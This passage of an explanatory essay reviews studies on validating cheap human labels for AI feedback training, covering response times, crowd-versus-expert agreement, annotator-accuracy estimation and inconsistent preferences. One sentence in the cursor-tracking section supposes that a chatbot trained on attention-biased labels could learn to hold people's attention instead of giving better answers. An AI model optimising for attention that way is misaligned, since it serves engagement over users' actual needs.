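T₀ × tanh(d/2) / (d/2)

where T₀ is the average time for two equally good options. Suppose T₀ is 10 seconds. A pair on which the person would pick the better option 73% of the time (d = 1) takes 9.2 seconds on average, and one on which they would pick it 98% of the time (d = 4) takes 4.8 seconds. Response time therefore says little about whether a close preference is slight or moderate, and more about whether a clear preference is very strong. Individual times also vary widely around these averages.

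These times cover only the decision. Before deciding between two chatbot answers, a person has to read them, which can take minutes and depends on the length of the text and the speed of the reader. This variation in reading time can easily obscure a few seconds of hesitation.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, designed a training method that accounts for such differences. They group comparisons whose response times should be comparable, such as those by one annotator on texts of similar length, and rank each group from fastest to slowest. The reward model then learns to give the chosen answer a larger lead in score over the rejected one when the choice ranks as faster. Because the method uses only the order within each group, it doesn't treat a slow reader's 60-second choice as a weaker preference than a fast reader's 20-second choice.

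For a group of two comparisons, let s₁ be the predicted score difference for the faster choice and s₂ for the slower one. The model assigns the observed ranking a probability of

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

and training makes this as large as possible. Differences of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.49, while 1 and 2, which would make the slower preference the stronger one, give only 0.22. The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with no preference either way, ranked last, which pushes both differences above zero so that the chosen answers score higher. With a single comparison in the group, the expression reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula.

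In simulations with artificial response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as standard training to reach the same accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs of AI answers, each labeled by four of 227 annotators. They trained reward models with one label per pair and tested them on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.

| Source of the strength ranking | RewardBench 2 score |
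|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 52.6 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Annotator's own statement ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |

Response time did no better than a random order, and both did worse than leaving preference strength out. One likely reason is that the recorded time covered several other tasks as well as the choice itself. Annotators also had to say how strong their preference was, compare the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and justify their verdicts.

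Another problem was that response time partly reflected text length. For a typical annotator, response time had a correlation of 0.47 with length but only −0.08 with agreement among the annotators, which the researchers used as a stand-in for true strength. (The negative sign is expected, since faster choices should be stronger.) Comparing only texts of similar length weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05. Longer texts tended to have slightly less agreement, so length accounted for part of the already weak link between response time and agreement.

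Kaufmann and colleagues think response time might work better when annotators only have to choose. The image study gives this some support, because people made a simple choice before rating their confidence, and their response time carried some information about that confidence. But people can take in images much faster than they can read two long answers.

Agreement among annotators worked better, matching standard training with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement took four labels per pair, so using 70% of the pairs would require 2.8 times as many labels as standard training on all of them. This is a saving only for developers who already collect several labels per pair. For them, the ranking method seems worthwhile, since feeding the same agreement information directly into standard training raised the score by only half a point.

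### Predicting a quick choice

Most of these studies compare a signal with a choice that the same person made moments later, so even perfect agreement would show only that the signal is as good as that quick choice. Chang and colleagues deliberately chose topics that workers did not know well, so many workers had little chance of noticing a factual error.

Suppose cursor movements predict a worker's choice 64% of the time, and the worker's choice matches an expert's careful verdict 70% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the cursor-based prediction will match the expert's verdict on about 56% of pairs (0.64 × 0.7 + 0.36 × 0.3). Related errors could make the figure higher or lower.

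Related errors are likely because attention can shape a choice as well as reflect it. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which manipulating people's attention influenced what they chose. If an attractive opening or a position on the screen leads someone to read more of one answer, they may choose it because they read more of it. Cursor movements would then predict the choice well because they track the attention that biased it. A chatbot trained on such labels could learn to hold people's attention instead of giving them better answers.

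Signs of hesitation may be more useful than signs of preference, since a key press already records the preference. Their value depends on whether hesitant choices are more often wrong. Papadopoulos and colleagues could compare eye movements only with people's own confidence, and a person misled by a fluent but false answer may choose it quickly and feel sure. To test whether hesitation predicts error, researchers could record cursor movements and response times on pairs where experts have already established the better answer, then check whether the labels agree more with the experts' once hesitant choices are dropped.

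## Crowd workers and experts labelling the same items

The most direct way to validate a cheap label is to have crowd workers and experts label the same items. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues did this in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008) for five language tasks that experts had already labelled, using ten Mechanical Turk workers per item. Workers rated the emotions in headlines and the similarity of two words. They also decided whether one sentence followed from another, which of two events came first, and which sense of "president" a passage used. All 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

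### How many workers match one expert

A single expert's ratings of the headlines correlated with the other experts' ratings at 0.58 on average, and a single worker's at 0.43. Averaging four workers' ratings was enough to match one expert, but the number needed varied a lot between emotions.

| Rating | One worker | Ten workers, averaged | One expert | Workers needed to match the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
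| Anger | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 2 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 | more than 10 |

Matching one expert is a harder standard when the experts agree more with each other. Two workers were enough for anger, partly because the experts agreed only weakly about it. The experts were much more consistent on fear, and the formula for averaging ratings suggests that matching one of them would have taken about 15 workers.

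Workers' labels also matched the experts' closely on the other tasks. When workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, the majority of ten matched the expert label 89.7% of the time. Experts had agreed with one another on 91% to 96% of items, depending on the part of the collection. When workers chose the sense of "president" in 177 passages, their majority label differed from the expert label on only one. That passage was about the president of Egypt. The expert label was wrong, identifying him as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers chose the correct sense.

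Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict emotions from headlines. On five of the seven scales, the program performed better when trained on one set of workers' labels than on one expert's labels. They suggest that a single expert's bias affects all of that expert's labels, whereas several workers contribute to each crowd set and their biases partly cancel.

These results are good evidence that several crowd workers can replace an expert on tasks that a fluent reader can do in seconds with everything needed on the screen. Mistakes on such tasks are mostly slips and differences of taste, and averaging removes much of both. There is less reason to expect four workers to replace a doctor checking a dose, because possibly none of them would know the right one.

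### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Some workers are much more accurate than others, and a few workers often label most of the items, so it helps to know whose labels to trust. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each worker's accuracy without knowing the right answers. The method starts with a guess at the answers and then repeats two steps: it estimates each worker's accuracy from the current answers, and uses those accuracies to work out the most likely answers.

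Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat each judge which answer is better in the same 100 pairs. All three agree on 51 pairs. Ann disagrees with the other two on 11, Ben on 15 and Cat on 23.

1. Take the majority's choice as the provisional answer. Ann matches it on 89 pairs, Ben on 85 and Cat on 77.
2. Treat these figures as accuracies and calculate how likely each provisional answer is to be right. Where Ann is alone, the odds in favour of Ben and Cat are (0.85/0.15) × (0.77/0.23) ÷ (0.89/0.11), or 2.3 to 1, which is a probability of 70%. Where Cat is alone, the majority is right with a probability of 93%.
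3. Score the workers again, giving partial credit. Ann now gets 0.3 of a point for each of the 11 pairs on which she was alone, where before she got nothing. The new accuracies are 88% for Ann, 82% for Ben and 72% for Cat.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing, which happens at 90%, 80% and 70%.

With these final accuracies, Ben and Cat have only a 51% chance of being right when they outvote Ann. Majority voting would have treated those 11 pairs like any others, but they are the ones most worth sending to an expert. (The full method estimates a separate error rate for each true label, so it can distinguish a worker who misses dangerous answers from one who raises false alarms.)

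This works because the three rates of agreement between workers (74%, 66% and 62%) are enough to determine three accuracies, provided that the workers err independently and mostly do better than chance. When workers share an error, the estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose Ann is still right 90% of the time, but Ben and Cat each pick the longer answer in 95% of pairs, regardless of which is better, and the longer answer is better in 70%. Ben and Cat are then each right 68% of the time. They agree with each other on 90.5% of pairs and with Ann on only 64%, so the method estimates that Ben and Cat are 95% accurate and Ann 66%. These figures are actually estimates of how often each of them picks the longer answer.

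Snow and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring each worker's error rates on items with expert labels. The simplest version of this method weights each vote by the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the worker's accuracy. In the example, the odds would be 9 on Ann's side and (0.68/0.32)², or 4.5, on Ben and Cat's, so Ann would win. The calculation still treats Ben and Cat as two independent opinions, so it gives Ann a 67% chance of being right when the true figure is about 79%. On the real data, Snow and colleagues used a fuller version with a separate error rate for each true label. It raised accuracy over simple voting by an average of 4.0 percentage points for the sentence task and 3.4 for the ordering of events.

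### Do disagreements change the ranking of systems?

Two well-known studies asked whether different judges would rank the same systems differently, and they came to opposite conclusions.

The US standards institute NIST runs TREC, a series of workshops that test search systems on shared collections of documents. Normally one assessor decides which documents are relevant to a topic. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) examined what would happen with other assessors. According to *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), two further assessors judged a sample of the documents for each topic. The overlap between assessors was only 0.36, measured as the documents they agreed were relevant as a share of those that any of them called relevant.

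Voorhees then built alternative answer keys by randomly picking one of the three assessors for each topic, which allows 3^m keys for m topics, and ranked the systems under many of them. The rankings hardly changed, with about 94% of pairs of systems keeping their order. Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) was 0.89.

In the second study, *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark up to five errors in each segment (usually a sentence) of the news translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. A major error normally counted for five points and a minor error for one. For comparison, other professionals and crowd workers rated the same translations from 0 to 6, and the competition's own human ratings were already available. Each language pair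 had ten versions of the translations, including two or three by human translators.

Readers can use the published scores to count how often each method ranks two versions in the same order as the professionals who marked errors.

| Who judged, and how | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Other professionals, 0–6 scale | 98% | 98% |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | 91% | 60% |
| The competition's own ratings | 64% | 50% |

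A random order would score 50%. The first two rows use the same scale, so the difference between them comes mainly from who did the rating. The comparison is imperfect because each segment got three ratings from professionals and only one from the crowd, and several of the Chinese-to-English systems were close in quality. But the crowd also reversed some larger differences. Professionals gave one human translation from Chinese 3.6 penalty points per segment and the best machine translation 5.0. Crowd workers ranked that human translation seventh out of ten, and it came last in the competition's ratings.

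The competition's English-to-German ratings did poorly even though they came from researchers and translators rather than crowd workers, so expertise was evidently not enough. The competition averaged less than one usable rating for every two segments, and it rated different documents for different systems. Freitag and colleagues had each professional judge all ten versions of the same documents, so a harsh judge was harsh to all of them. This mattered because the harshest Chinese-to-English judge gave 26% more penalty points than average and the most lenient gave 29% fewer.

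### Why the two studies differ

Voorhees compared assessors who were all plausible judges of the topic, while Freitag and colleagues compared professionals with people who often could not see the errors. For translations from Chinese, the competition's crowd workers compared each translation with an English reference, without consulting the original. When Freitag and colleagues compared professionals with other professionals, they got much the same result as Voorhees. The professionals' scores for single segments correlated at only about 0.5, but their rankings of systems were almost identical.

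Another difference, and I think the more important one for AI feedback, lies in what the judges were labelling.

An assessor's quirks seldom favour one search engine, because a document has the same relevance label whichever engine finds it. Translation systems each produce their own text, so a rater's taste in style can favour one system over another. One of the German versions was written by linguists who paraphrased an existing translation as freely as they could. The professionals who marked errors ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation, while the crowd workers ranked it fifth and the competition's raters ranked it last. This fits the researchers' explanation that less careful judges prefer literal translations because those are easier to check.

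The reliability of crowd ratings also depends on the quality of the systems being rated. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting crowd ratings used older, weaker translation systems. Crowd workers can recognise garbled text, but once every translation reads well, the remaining differences are mostly in accuracy, and a fluent mistranslation looks fine to someone who does not check the original.

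Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's test on a 2019 collection that developers of modern search systems use heavily. Eight academics judged the documents again, two per topic. Their overlap with the original judgments was even lower, at 0.15, perhaps because the topics were short queries with no description of what the searcher wanted and the judges used four grades of relevance. The overall ranking of systems again changed little, with a tau of 0.897. But some systems fell substantially under the new judgments, often ones built on large language models or trained to imitate them. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against one set of judgments had fitted these systems to the original assessors' opinions. If so, the assessors' quirks favoured particular systems despite the high overall tau.

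Chatbot answers resemble translations more than search results because each model writes its own text in its own style, the best models are close in quality, and their errors are easy to miss. The translation study is therefore the better guide to whether cheap labels will rank chatbots correctly.

### Agreement in preference data

Early RLHF projects compared their hired labellers with their own researchers. In *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that labellers chose the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022) reported about 63% agreement between researchers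 and crowd workers, where chance would give 50%. The projects used different prompts and answers, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that Anthropic's workers were worse.

The researchers in these comparisons were experts on the purpose of the labels, but usually not on the subject of the answers. High agreement with them shows that labellers understood the task, but it is weak evidence that either group would notice a factual error, such as a wrong dose. Even medical professionals missed most of the faulty sections in Cecil and Freedman's study, so professional credentials alone do not make someone a good reference.

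In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tried to find out whether disagreement comes from the items, the annotators or the wording of the task. They had 33 computer science students label 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset in two formats. In one, students rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers and chose the better one, or neither. Each item had two annotators, who labelled it in both formats.

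Agreement here was about the same for comparisons and ratings, although developers usually prefer comparisons because they expect people to agree more on them. Students made the same choice on 59% of direct comparisons (a kappa of 0.40) and on 54% of the comparisons implied by their ratings (0.38). But the two formats often produced different labels, as a student's direct choice matched the one implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time.

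Dsouza and Kovatchev also flagged items on which the two students were far apart, and found that only about a quarter of the flagged items were the same in both formats. They conclude that few items are ambiguous in themselves and that disagreement depends largely on the format and the annotators. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because wide disagreement between just two students is a noisy sign of ambiguity. An item on which students disagree widely half the time would be flagged in both formats only a quarter of the time. No one repeated the task in the same format either, so some of the apparent effect of wording may be ordinary inconsistency.

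Dropping the flagged items, 13% of the comparisons, raised kappa on the combined choice and strength of preference from 0.43 to 0.72. Dsouza and Kovatchev consider the remaining data high quality, but removing the items on which two people disagree is bound to raise their agreement. Checking whether the remaining labels are better would require comparing them with someone else's labels.

The study also included AI labellers, all small models by current standards. When the researchers inferred each model's preferences from how predictable the two answers were to it, most pairs of models agreed strongly, with a kappa above 0.8, but the models agreed much less with the students. The method of Dawid and Skene would wrongly rate the models as more accurate than the people if it were given labels like these.

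### When experts disagree

All of these comparisons need an expert verdict as the reference, but on some questions experts agree little more often than chance. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, found this when they built a test of whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Each proposal went to four researchers, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

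Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time. After discussion, the figure was 68% for preferences held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues credit the combination of discussion and filtering by confidence, but their breakdown suggests that discussion alone did little. Across all confidence levels, agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion. Among strongly confident preferences, it rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 76 and 65 comparisons, that rise could easily be chance.

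Requiring a larger gap in scores helped more clearly. Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on the five-point scale, and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Unlike the filter on the students' labels, this one was checked against people who had no part in the filtering. These other researchers matched the labels an estimated 77% of the time. The estimate combines scores from different researchers because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. On the 50 pairs where one had, agreement was 83%.

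The best AI model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance within the margin of error. Fable 5 matched the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched them on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same one. Accuracy that far below chance means it was applying a different standard. The instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models often did.

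The human labels also have limits. A reader of the LessWrong forum's post on *TASTE* calculated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. The paper's timetable supports that figure. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the labels show which ones experts favoured but not which would have turned out better.

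An AI model sorted the experts' disagreements in the recorded discussions by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Such errors are worth correcting before the label is used as a reference. But more careful reading would not settle the 23% that came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

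Giving cheaper judges an expert's written standards may not help them judge as the expert would. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. They adjusted a small AI model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate each expert, giving it either the expert's background alone or the background plus the expert's stated criteria. Adding the criteria made the imitation worse for seven of the nine experts and better for one.

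One explanation is that experts rely on knowledge they cannot put into words. Another is that they wrote the criteria after scoring and were partly rationalising, and a third is that a small model makes poor use of long instructions. The comparison also counted only exact matches with an expert's score, which is a strict test. In a separate breakdown by quality, the model matched the experts' innovativeness scores only 4% of the time, so low that it was probably using a different part of the scale. The study is therefore a reason to test written criteria before relying on them, but it does not prove that they fail with human workers. The experts were not fully consistent themselves, since they changed most of the scores they revisited three months later, each by one point.

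Averaging several experts' labels is sensible when they differ through oversight. When they differ over what matters, the average may be a view that none of them holds, and Lin and colleagues suggest modelling the range of expert opinion instead. For a validation study, this means reporting the proxy's agreement with each expert as well as with the average, because crowd labels that agree closely with one school of experts and poorly with another have a different fault from labels that agree moderately with both.

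### Flaws that both groups miss

Comparing labels draws attention to the items on which people disagree. Snow and colleagues found the mislabelled Egyptian president because the workers disagreed with the expert. If the workers had made the same mistake, the item would have counted as a success. Similarly, Cecil and Freedman's practitioners reviewed only disputed sections, so they never saw errors that everyone had missed.

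The method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not caught can also estimate how many errors two judges both missed. Suppose a crowd worker finds 12 errors in a set of answers and a doctor finds 15, including 6 that the worker also found. The doctor caught half of the worker's 12, so if the two search independently, the doctor's 15 should be about half of all the errors, and there should be about 30 in total. Together they found 21, which leaves about 9 that both missed.

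The estimate of 9 missed errors depends on the same assumption as Dawid and Skene's method, and it is too low if some errors are hard for everyone. The 12 errors that the worker found would then be mostly easy ones, so the doctor's success rate on them would be misleadingly high.

Researchers can learn more by planting errors in the answers before anyone labels them, because they then know what both groups should have found. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a chatbot makes by itself, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one. When an answer has observable consequences, such as whether code runs or a patient recovers, researchers can check the labels against those consequences without relying on what either group noticed.

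## The same people judging quickly, slowly and repeatedly

When a crowd worker and a doctor disagree about an answer, the cause could be the doctor's training or the extra time the doctor spent. Researchers can separate the two by having one person judge the same item more than once. Comparing a person's quick judgment with a slower one made afterward shows the effect of extra time. Asking the same question again later shows how much of the disagreement between people comes from each person's own inconsistency.

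### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to predict what people would conclude after several minutes, using mostly quicker answers as training data.

Part of their motive was long-term AI safety. One proposal for keeping very capable AI in line with human wishes is to have it make each decision as a person would, rather than pursue goals it is given. Evans and colleagues argue that this is promising only if the AI imitates careful decisions, which are slow to collect. Checking one recorded lecture for errors, for example, might take five hours. The research organisation Ought, which ran the project with a team at Oxford, also saw it as a first step towards a more ambitious scheme. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* outlines this scheme, in which an AI learns to predict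 judgments that people reach with more and more assistance. The AI should also recognise unfamiliar cases and ask a person for guidance.

Volunteers recruited through social media answered two kinds of question. On estimation questions, they gave the probability that one quantity was smaller than another, for example that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They had 15 seconds for a first answer, 60 more seconds to change it, and then another 180. They were not allowed to look anything up. On fact-checking questions, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true. They could use a search engine and had periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

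The project collected 18,577 judgments on 2,379 estimation questions and 7,974 judgments on 1,769 political statements. About a third were slow judgments, an average of about 2.6 per estimation question and 1.5 per statement.

Everyone who gave a slow answer had also given a fast one. To imitate a dataset with few slow answers, the researchers hid most of them from the algorithms during training, leaving only 3% in the most extreme case. The algorithms then predicted slow answers that the researchers had set aside for testing. The score was the average squared error, so predicting 70% for someone who said 80% gives an error of 0.1², or 0.01.

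| Prediction method | Estimation, all slow answers | Estimation, 3% of slow answers | Fact-checks, all slow answers | Fact-checks, 3% of slow answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Standard recommender algorithm | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Knowing the right answer and people's average response to it | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
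| Always guessing 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

On estimation questions, the regression's error was 29% lower than that of always guessing 50% with all the slow answers, and 17% lower with few of them. The 17% reduction doesn't show that the quick answers helped, because the researchers did not report a comparison model trained on the few remaining slow answers alone. They had also hidden the person's own quick answer for about 80% of the test items, so most predictions relied on how other people had answered. The errors are therefore weak evidence of how well someone's quick answer can substitute for their own slow one.

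The researchers' plots of fast against slow answers are more useful here. People often started at 50% and became more confident with time, while those who were confident from the start changed their answers less. Stated confidence, like hesitation, could therefore help a developer decide which quick judgments to follow up, though neither catches confident mistakes.

### Why the dataset disappointed

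Evans and colleagues concluded that their data was unlikely to be a good testing ground, and they gave three main reasons.

The fast and slow answers were too similar for a prediction method to learn much from the difference between them. Slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped. People could also stop early, so some "slow" answers took under 30 seconds.

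Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. Recommender algorithms work by finding people who respond alike, but half the volunteers answered five questions or fewer. When the researchers ranked people on half of their answers and checked the ranking on the other half, they could not rule out that the best two-thirds were equally skilled.

There were also too few questions for an algorithm to learn to predict from a question's wording whether people would find it hard. The researchers tried language models, but these overfitted the small dataset. No method did better than the regression, which ignored both the wording and who was answering.

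For a future attempt, the researchers recommend tasks that need more thought and research, where each bit of extra work slightly improves the answer. They would collect many more answers per person, add practice questions and remove ambiguous ones. They would also ask for richer responses than a probability, since many questions drew answers close to either certainty or 50%. A much larger set of questions would help, and most of its labels could be quick judgments.

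Today's language models should make the third problem much easier because they contain a great deal of information about the subjects of such questions. As an indication of the possible gain, the table shows an error of about 0.11 for predictions that used the right answer and people's average responses to true and false statements, but nobody's response to the particular question. The first two problems would remain because they are about people.

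Evans and colleagues also suggest using tasks that have no objective answer. They tried one, asking researchers how useful machine learning papers were for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. Choosing between chatbot answers is more like that task than like estimating the weight of a whale.

### What more time adds

The study design may partly explain the small difference between fast and slow answers, since people may be reluctant to change an answer they have just entered. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) tested this with both separate groups and people who answered twice.

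The 1,706 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, each answered 12 problems with tempting wrong answers. In one problem, participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Many people rate her as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers set no time limits. They told some people to give the first answer that came to mind and others to reflect deeply, while a control group gave its best answers.

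| Instructions | Typical time per problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 25 seconds | 52.2% |
| Give your best answer | 33 seconds | 58.9% |
| Reflect deeply | 41 seconds | 61.6% |
| Answer at once, then reflect and answer again | – | 50.7%, then 59.1% |

Hurrying people lowered their accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, while asking them to reflect raised it by only 2.7. That gain was no longer statistically significant once Lawson and colleagues allowed for differences in what people in each group already knew. People who answered twice ended up about as accurate as the control group, so giving a quick answer first did little harm. They did slightly worse than people who only reflected, but that difference was also statistically borderline. Having people answer twice therefore explains at most a small part of the similarity that Evans and colleagues found.

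Knowledge made a much larger difference than speed. A day or more before the main test, participants had answered simpler questions that required the same statistical rules. In the control group, people who missed both questions on a rule solved 26.5% of the harder problems that depended on it, compared with 68.5% for people who got both right. Knowing an unrelated rule also predicted success, though less strongly, so some of this gap reflects general ability.

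The researchers caution against generalising from statistical puzzles to other problems or to matters of taste. Still, the result suggests that a slow judgment is a better reference mainly when the extra time lets people get new information. A crowd worker who doesn't know the right dose might find it by looking it up, but won't work it out by rereading the answer for five minutes.

Another person's answer can also give a judge new information. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers answered three kinds of question and then reconsidered an earlier answer, either their own or another worker's. Accuracy rose from 83% to 88% on a multiple-choice mathematics task and from 38% to 40% on questions about the timing of events. The workers' guesses of film ratings from written reviews also got closer to the true scores.

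Agreement between workers also rose on all three tasks, as it tends to when judges see one another's answers. The results combine both kinds of revision, so they don't show how much people gain from reconsidering their own answers. Tao and colleagues put five AI models through the same procedure. None improved consistently, and all five got worse on film ratings. Part of that drop came from instructions that invited disagreement, and the drop shrank when the researchers told the models to revise only if they found a specific error.

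### Committing to a label before seeing help

A developer can give annotators new information between their first and second judgments. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) did this in *PrivacyAlign* with messages that AI agents had written on a user's behalf. In one example, an aid worker asks for an email to a logistics officer listing the households that need food rations. One version gives names, family sizes and registration numbers, and the other adds medical notes about malnourished children.

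Annotators marked whether each of two messages leaked private information or left out something useful, chose the better one and explained why. They then saw an AI-generated comparison of the information in the two messages and could revise any of their answers. The comparison made no judgment about privacy. Tamber and colleagues wanted it to help annotators correct oversights without influencing their first verdict.

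Some evidence supports this caution. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected labels that an AI had suggested. Those with favourable attitudes towards AI left more wrong labels in place. More sceptical annotators changed more correct labels but were more accurate overall. The comparison covers only the minority of annotators who chose to answer the survey on attitudes.

The final PrivacyAlign dataset contains 3,516 annotations of 1,350 pairs. Two annotators agreed on the preferred message 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61. The researchers do not report how often people changed their labels after seeing the comparison, or whether the changes brought them closer to the researchers' own careful labels. The shared AI-generated list may also have raised agreement, since annotators who rely on it may all miss a leak it leaves out.

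Saving both versions of each label would turn this procedure into a validation study with almost no extra work. The first label is the proxy signal, the revised label is a somewhat better reference judgment, and both come from the same person. If annotators rarely changed their labels, or if their changes made the labels worse, the developer could drop the second step.

### Asking the same question twice

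Asking a person the same question again, with no new information, measures how consistent they are. Suppose a worker judges the same preference pairs twice, several weeks apart, and makes the same choice on 82% of them. If the worker has a stable preference on every pair and makes errors independently, each choice matches that preference 90% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² is 0.82. Two workers with identical preferences and this error rate would also agree on only 82% of pairs. If two workers with this error rate agree on 73%, their underlying preferences differ on about 14% of pairs (0.86 × 0.82 + 0.14 × 0.18 is roughly 0.73). Without the repeated judgments, they might seem to have different preferences on all 27% of the pairs where their choices differ.

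This calculation assumes that the worker has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on opinion survey research, particularly a 1964 study by Philip Converse. He found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times, apparently because they had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

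Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' responses on a spectrum. Non-attitudes are at one end and carry no information about what a person values. Constructed preferences, in the middle, carry some, but people form them on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording can produce a different answer. Genuine preferences are at the other end and stay fairly stable over time and across wordings. Measurement failures, such as an annotator misunderstanding the task, are a separate category.

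Developers can look for these problems by repeating an item later, rewording it, swapping the order of the answers, or comparing responses to several items that involve the same value. None of these checks catches an annotator who consistently misreads the instructions, for example by taking "helpful" to mean "comforting".

The researchers applied two of the checks to existing data. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 683 cases where one person had rated two very similar items, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100.

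The 20% figure probably overstates the inconsistency, because only 65 of the 136 cases involved identical text. In the other 71, the prompt or the answer differed, perhaps only slightly, which may have justified a different score. The researchers do not say how many identical items received similar scores, so we can't calculate a true repeat rate.

They examined 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and chatbot were the same, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. That split depends on their view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. The person who rated the greeting might have meant "nothing special" by 50 and "nothing wrong" by 100. Such inconsistent use of the scale might not affect a choice between two greetings.

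The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Neither dataset covers choices between two answers, which developers usually collect for RLHF.

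### Does filtering remove noise or opinions?

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases labels towards permissiveness. They are right that this is more than harmless noise, because errors scattered evenly around a shared opinion would not shift the average. But at least three explanations fit the result, and filtering is a good idea under only one of them.

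The inconsistent annotators may have been careless. Suppose consistent people give a dangerous prompt 90 and a harmless one 10, and a careless person picks a random number half the time. The careless person's averages will be 70 and 30. If most prompts are dangerous, careless people will look permissive, and removing them will improve the labels.

They may instead have held more permissive views and been less sure of them. Someone like this might average 70 on the dangerous prompt and 5 on the harmless one. Filtering would then remove an opinion along with the noise. Careless people, but not permissive ones, should rate harmless prompts as more harmful than others do, so scores on those prompts can distinguish the two explanations.

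Third, the scale itself may have produced the pattern. Suppose two people's ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 20 points, one person's around 60 and the other's around 100. Because 100 is the top of the scale, anything higher counts as 100. On repeated items, the first person's scores will differ by at least 15 points about 59% of the time, and the second person's only about 32%. Both are equally erratic, but a filter would remove the first. People who rate everything near zero would also look consistent, so the direction of this effect depends on how many annotators rate near each end.

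The 18.6% figure also needs a baseline, because removing annotators at random reverses some verdicts too. If five annotators split three to two and a developer drops two of them at random, the majority changes 30% of the time.

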